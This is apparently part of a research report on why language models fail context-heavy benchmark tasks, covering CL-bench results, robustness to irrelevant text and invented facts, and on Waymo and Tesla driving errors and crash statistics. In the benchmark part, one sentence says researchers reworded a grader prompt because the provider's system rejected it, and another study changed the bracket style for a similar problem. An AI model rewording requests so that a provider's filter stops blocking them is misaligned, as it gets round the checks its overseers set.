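In July 2026, Zhong and colleagues tested 12 methods for searching the context, reorganising it or checking the answer, and none raised GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench by more than one point. This suggests that the model's errors didn't come mainly from failing to find information. Without them, at the medium reasoning setting used in the tests, the model solved 22.55% of tasks and met 76.01% of the individual requirements.

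They sorted the requirements into content requirements, which concern the facts an answer gives, and specifications, which concern its form or procedure, such as its format, the order of its steps, the checks it must include or the actions it must avoid. A requirement was labelled only if two automatic classifiers agreed. The classifiers labelled 55.4% of requirements as specifications and 22.6% as content, and left the rest unlabelled.

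Only 23.3% of the specifications could be inferred from the question alone, but 95.5% had a basis in the task or its context, usually an explicit statement. The available excerpts were too short to judge another 4.1%. The remaining 70 specifications, or 0.4%, had no basis in either, so they can account for failures in at most 70 of the 1,899 tasks.

Missed specifications were especially common when GPT-5.1 failed a task by a single requirement. This happened in 281 tasks, and the missed requirement was a specification in 75.3% of them. Meeting those single requirements would have raised the share of solved tasks from about 23% to 37%. But these tasks make up only about a fifth of the failures, so most failures involved two or more missed requirements.

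Specifications do not seem to be harder than other requirements overall. Zhong and colleagues give GPT-5.1's success rate for eight types of specification, and the weighted average is about 77%, close to the 76% for all requirements. Specifications cause many failures partly because there are so many of them. Some types were harder than others, with GPT-5.1 meeting 65.9% of specifications about completeness compared with 81.0% of those about checks and special cases.

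When the researchers asked the model to list the specifications before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of those the graders would check, so it could find and understand most of them when asked. With this list in the prompt, the model solved 26.09% of tasks, up from 22.55%. It solved 28.14% when it also checked its answer against the list and repaired any violations. With this full method, Gemini 3 Pro also improved, from 16.14% to 22.31%.

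The benefit of such lists depended on the specifications of the task itself, not only on what the model might have learned about graders from seeing example lists for other tasks. When the model was given a list made for a different task, it scored lower than when it answered directly.

The model still failed more than 70% of tasks after listing nearly all the specifications, so noticing the requirements was only part of the difficulty. This resembles the earlier case of a language model that calculated which button to press and then pressed another.

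### What all-or-nothing scoring measures

*ContextGuard* (2026) points out that a response can follow the main line of reasoning and still fail because it misses a few scattered requirements. If a model meets each requirement independently with the same probability p, its chance of solving a task with 16.6 requirements is p^16.6.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 76% | 1% |
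| 91.4% | 22.5% |
| 95% | 43% |
| 99% | 85% |

GPT-5.1 met 76% of requirements but solved 22.55% of tasks, over 20 times as many as this calculation predicts. Its failures must therefore cluster, with some responses meeting every requirement and others missing many. Differences in the number of requirements also explain part of the gap. A task with only five requirements would be solved 25% of the time if the model had a 76% chance of meeting each one independently.

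The last row of the table also shows how grading errors can add up. If the grader wrongly rejected 1% of the requirements that a response met, a perfect response would fail about 15% of the time. Without a human score for comparison, it is unclear how close to 100% any model could get.

Whether such strict scoring is reasonable depends on what the model left out. Launching a drone without permission to use the airspace is a serious failure, even if the rest of the plan is right. A missing heading in a report may not matter. Both errors lower the share of tasks solved by the same amount, while the share of requirements met can stay high despite a serious error.

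### Everyday chats and records

CL-bench Life, a related benchmark from April 2026, replaces expert documents with group chats, fitness logs, game records and successive versions of documents. Its 405 tasks have an average of 13.2 requirements each. At its release, the best of ten models solved 19.3% of tasks, and the average was 13.8%.

In *Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026), Qi, Hu and colleagues tested four newer models on all 405 tasks. The models either answered directly or first listed what the user required and what they needed to look up, then wrote an answer, checked it on both points and repaired it if necessary.

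| Model | Solved when answering directly | Solved with questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 19.0% | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.5% | 28.4% |
| GLM-5 | 9.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.1% | 16.5% |
| Average | 14.6% | 21.0% |

These four do not include the strongest public models of late 2026, which may do better. Small changes in grading also make it harder to compare scores across papers. Qi and colleagues reworded the opening of the grader's instructions because the provider's system rejected it. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, had a similar problem with the original CL-bench, so they changed the bracket style. They expect similar results but can't guarantee identical ones.

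A model can overlook a requirement from earlier in the conversation. In one task, a user pasted in 50 chess games and mentioned not being comfortable with algebraic notation, the standard shorthand for chess moves. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better. All four models used algebraic notation when they answered directly. When they listed the requirements first, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 took the user's preference into account and solved the task.

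Qi and colleagues call a requirement implicit if fewer than 60% of its main words appear in the final request. This test is crude, but models answering directly met more of the explicit requirements (81%) than the implicit ones (67%). With the questions, they met 74% of the implicit ones, while their results on explicit ones barely changed.

Much of the benefit came from general advice. The researchers tested the parts of their method on GPT-6-Luna by adding them one at a time. A fixed set of instructions, the same for every task, raised the share of solved tasks from 12.1% to 17.0%. These included looking for later corrections and listing every item that fits the user's criteria. Adding the questions about the particular task raised the share to 18.8%. Checking and repairing the answer then lowered it to 16.5%, although the share of individual requirements met rose slightly. Neither of these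 last changes was clearly larger than chance variation.

Context length made little difference here. The share of requirements met was only 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points lower for the longest quarter of contexts than for the shortest, depending on the method. Models had more trouble with numbers. Even with the questions, they met 71.4% of requirements that mentioned a number or count, compared with 79.2% of the others.

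### Does irrelevant text change the answer?

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. If irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy on one question from 90% to 40% and raises it on another from 40% to 90%, the average doesn't change.

In *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put 10,000 tokens of meaningless, randomly generated words before questions from four standard tests. Each model answered every question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any test. But on the tenth of questions where the text did the most harm, its accuracy fell by 4.3 to 12.2 points, after a correction for chance.

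Other models were less stable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 3.0 points on average but by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. On the same questions, the meaningless words raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average accuracy by 8.5 points.

The affected questions differed from model to model, and on two of the tests the changes in one model were on average uncorrelated with those in another. An engineer therefore can't identify the risky questions for one model by testing another. Results were somewhat more likely to change on questions that a model already answered inconsistently, but they could change in either direction.

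Many of these questions rely on knowledge from training, so they do not test whether a model answers correctly when the prompt contains everything it needs. But meaningless words can't change the correct answer, so the new errors do not come from missing information. The models answered with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning partly reduced the instability.

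### What if the prompt contains an invented fact?

A model may also accept a statement that the rest of its prompt doesn't support. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, October 2026) took questions about school mathematics problems that lacked the information needed for an answer, and added invented facts to the questions. Some of these facts supplied a number that would make an answer possible, while others were useless.

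In one example, the question asked for a total in dollars, but the problem gave no price. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio, the model pointed out that there was no financial information. When it added instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the original problem gave no price.

In four small open models (about 2 to 26 billion parameters), the share of responses that called the question unanswerable was 8 to 30 percentage points lower with a usable invention. The difference was smaller in larger models of the same family, but it did not disappear.

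These answers are not clearly mistakes, because a person who hears "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" would normally accept the price for the sake of the question, and Madiraju did not tell the models to rely only on the original problem. Accepting an invented fact is more worrying when it comes from a faulty search result or another AI system instead of the user.

Another test avoids this ambiguity. Madiraju gave the smallest model a partial solution to a problem, with a number near the end either deleted or replaced with a wrong one. The original problem contained everything needed to detect the error. The model reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time after the deletion but only 34.5% after the replacement, so it could usually work out the missing value but often failed to check a value it was given.

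Madiraju told this model to decide, before responding, whether to answer, ask for more information or reject the question. Its accuracy on answerable questions then fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and its success rate at rejecting self-contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%.

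## What have driverless cars shown?

Driverless cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still respond wrongly to things their sensors have detected. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same areas. But its cars have passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes, and both errors continued after software updates meant to prevent them. US regulators are still investigating the separate question of whether cameras alone give Tesla's cars enough information.

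### The argument for using only cameras

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long argued that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cars should be able to drive with cameras and neural networks. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic distance sensors in 2022.

Like Sutskever's argument about recognising objects at a glance, this suggests that sight provides enough information, but it doesn't suggest that training will find the rule people use. A camera may also record less than an eye sees, for example when the sun shines straight into it. And people crash in fog and glare, so a car that saw only as well as a person would still make some of the same mistakes.

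Waymo and many Chinese carmakers combine cameras with other sensors. Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark, although thick fog scatters its light. The case for combining these sensors is that they tend to fail under different conditions. If cameras miss one obstacle in 1,000 and radar misses one in 50, and the misses are independent, only one obstacle in 50,000 will be missed by both.

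According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated news summary, Musk also argues that sensors sometimes contradict each other, and that the resulting confusion is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Extra inputs can indeed make a trained system worse. Cloned driving policies, for example, performed worse when they were also given the car's recent path.

Musk's first argument relies on training to teach a network to use camera images well, but in his second he doubts that training would teach it to use radar well alongside them. Both arguments could still be right if learning to resolve conflicts between sensors is harder than learning to drive from images.

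### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system performs in poor visibility. Despite the system's name, a driver must supervise it in customers' cars. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which cites the electric-car site Electrek. In all nine crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras.

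On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA thinks the document may show that Tesla knew of weaknesses in its camera-only system. 快科技 also reports that Musk admitted in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available at the time.

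The investigation is an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. 试驾备忘录 still described it as under way on December 5, 2026.

The nine crashes don't establish whether the cameras provided enough information. If glare completely hid another car, no rule could have located that car from the images. But the images may still have shown that visibility was poor, which would have been enough reason to slow down or alert the driver. Whether an input is sufficient therefore depends on the decision it is used for.

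NHTSA is examining the alerts too. In 2024, Tesla changed the warning for impaired performance from red to yellow and removed its sound. In November 2026, Tesla released a version of Full Self-Driving that controls speed differently in bad weather, according to 试驾备忘录. This changes how the car responds to poor visibility without giving it more information.

To find out how much radar matters, investigators would have to compare crash rates for similar cars with and without it in the same conditions. A list of crashes in cars without radar can't provide that comparison.

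Other Tesla investigations concern errors that poor visibility may not explain. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas after cars using Full Self-Driving ran red lights and entered oncoming lanes, according to 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). NHTSA also closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little evidence of danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

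Outsiders often can't tell whether a crash resulted from missing information or a wrong response. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla blacked out the reasons in the public crash reports.

### Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on

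Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after media reports that one of its cars had driven around a stopped bus. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, but sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The software had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such errors until August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. The system then sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way.

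The cars had already begun to respond to the bus, so a failure to detect it can't explain these errors. Waymo did not say whether a neural network made the faulty prediction or the decision to move. The cause could be a learned error, a badly chosen priority between two rules, or both.

Between November 5 and 17, 2025, Waymo updated all the affected cars so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. It knew of 12 police citations related to the problem and no collisions.

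By January 23, 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, including some after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, then opened its own investigation. In November, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

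The update may still have had an effect. Waymo was expanding, so its cars probably met more school buses, and the later incidents may have had other causes. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that every car stopped, because a citation requires someone to record and report the violation.

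### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with two later accounts, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
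|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Passed ramp closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix, in six incidents | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating its software on June 16 and resumed on June 25 |
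| October 1 to November 6 | Entered closed lanes in eight incidents | Waymo updated its software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | California banned Waymo from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |

Around the time of the last incident, another Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The freeway ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

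Waymo said in its June recall report that the errors in May happened because the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone means the system did not extract the necessary information from its sensors, but if its priorities were wrong, it may have had that information and still chosen the wrong response. Waymo did not specify how many cars made each error, or whether a learned component was responsible.

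Missing information probably doesn't explain most of these cases. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, and The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the cars drove past closure signs, cones and flashing lights. But without the sensor recordings, outsiders can't rule out missing information for a particular car.

The June update addressed both possible causes. It made cars better at recognizing construction zones and made them give those zones higher priority and slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and let staff give more remote help.

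On November 19, Waymo filed two further recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before filing. It had no final fix for closed lanes as of November 30, so it was keeping its cars off freeways.

A similar problem came to light on a flooded road in April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns Waymo cars that could detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.

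### How do Waymo's crash rates compare with human drivers'?

Waymo has published crash figures for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The figures for human drivers are estimates for the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
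| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over 271.3 million miles, these rates amount to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end collisions.

Waymo counted its own crashes using the reports NHTSA requires driverless-car companies to file. It estimated human crash rates from police records and miles driven in the same counties, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

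Waymo also increased human drivers' injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. If it divided the reported rate by 0.68, the reduction without the adjustment would be about 74%. The airbag comparison uses no such adjustment and shows an 82% reduction, so the adjustment can't account for most of the difference.

The comparison has several other limits:

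- The human figures exclude freeways, so they can't show how Waymo compares with people there.
- They include tired, distracted and drunk drivers, and an alert driver would presumably do better than this average.
- They don't account for the time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night.
- The cities have little snow, so the result may not apply to snowy places.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage for Waymo. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in one of the four cities, Austin. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but the two analyses cover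 different periods and types of crash.

Tesla also publishes a safety report, which *Autonomous driving safety*, an investors' forum discussion, mentions alongside Waymo's. However, crash rates for customers' Teslas aren't directly comparable with rates for driverless cars, because the supervising driver can prevent crashes that the software would have caused. A fair comparison would need data from Tesla's driverless miles, the same definition of a crash, and crash rates for human drivers on the same roads.

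### Why a low crash rate can hide a consistent error

A car can respond wrongly every time it meets a rare situation without noticeably changing its crash rate. Suppose a situation occurs once every million miles, the car always gets it wrong, and one in 100 of these errors injures someone. These errors would add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68, still 82% below the rate for human drivers.

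Waymo's injury figures don't include errors that cause no crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour that led to a recall, or from the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November, so the figures include neither.

But 11 incidents are too few to show that the behaviour is safe. If each incident had an independent 20% chance of causing a collision, there would still be a 9% chance that none of the 11 did. A collision with construction workers or a child leaving a bus could also be far more serious than an ordinary crash.

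A crash rate is still a good guide to the total harm the cars cause, and a regulator could reasonably accept some unusual errors in exchange for far fewer injuries. But a low crash rate can't establish the premise, which is about responding correctly to each input.

### What do repeated corrections show about "eventually"?

Waymo's corrections resemble on-policy training, because the cars' own mistakes show which situations need attention. Corrections can also come quickly. Waymo began installing a fix for the type of error covered by the school-bus recall on November 5, 2025, about six weeks after the first known case on September 22.

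But correct behaviour doesn't always last. After an update changed another part of the system, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses when they should have waited. An engineer who improves one behaviour therefore has to check that others haven't become worse, including in rare situations.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again three days after the November 6 update. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with closed lanes, engineers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Simulations can supply more encounters, but they help only if they resemble real closures closely enough.

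The error persisted after hundreds of millions of miles and several rounds of correction. It is unclear from the successive incidents whether the error rate was falling, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly, and later closures may have differed from earlier ones.

These cases are an imperfect test of the premise, because the corrections included changes to priorities and operations as well as possible retraining. For example, keeping cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes without teaching them the correct response to a closed lane.
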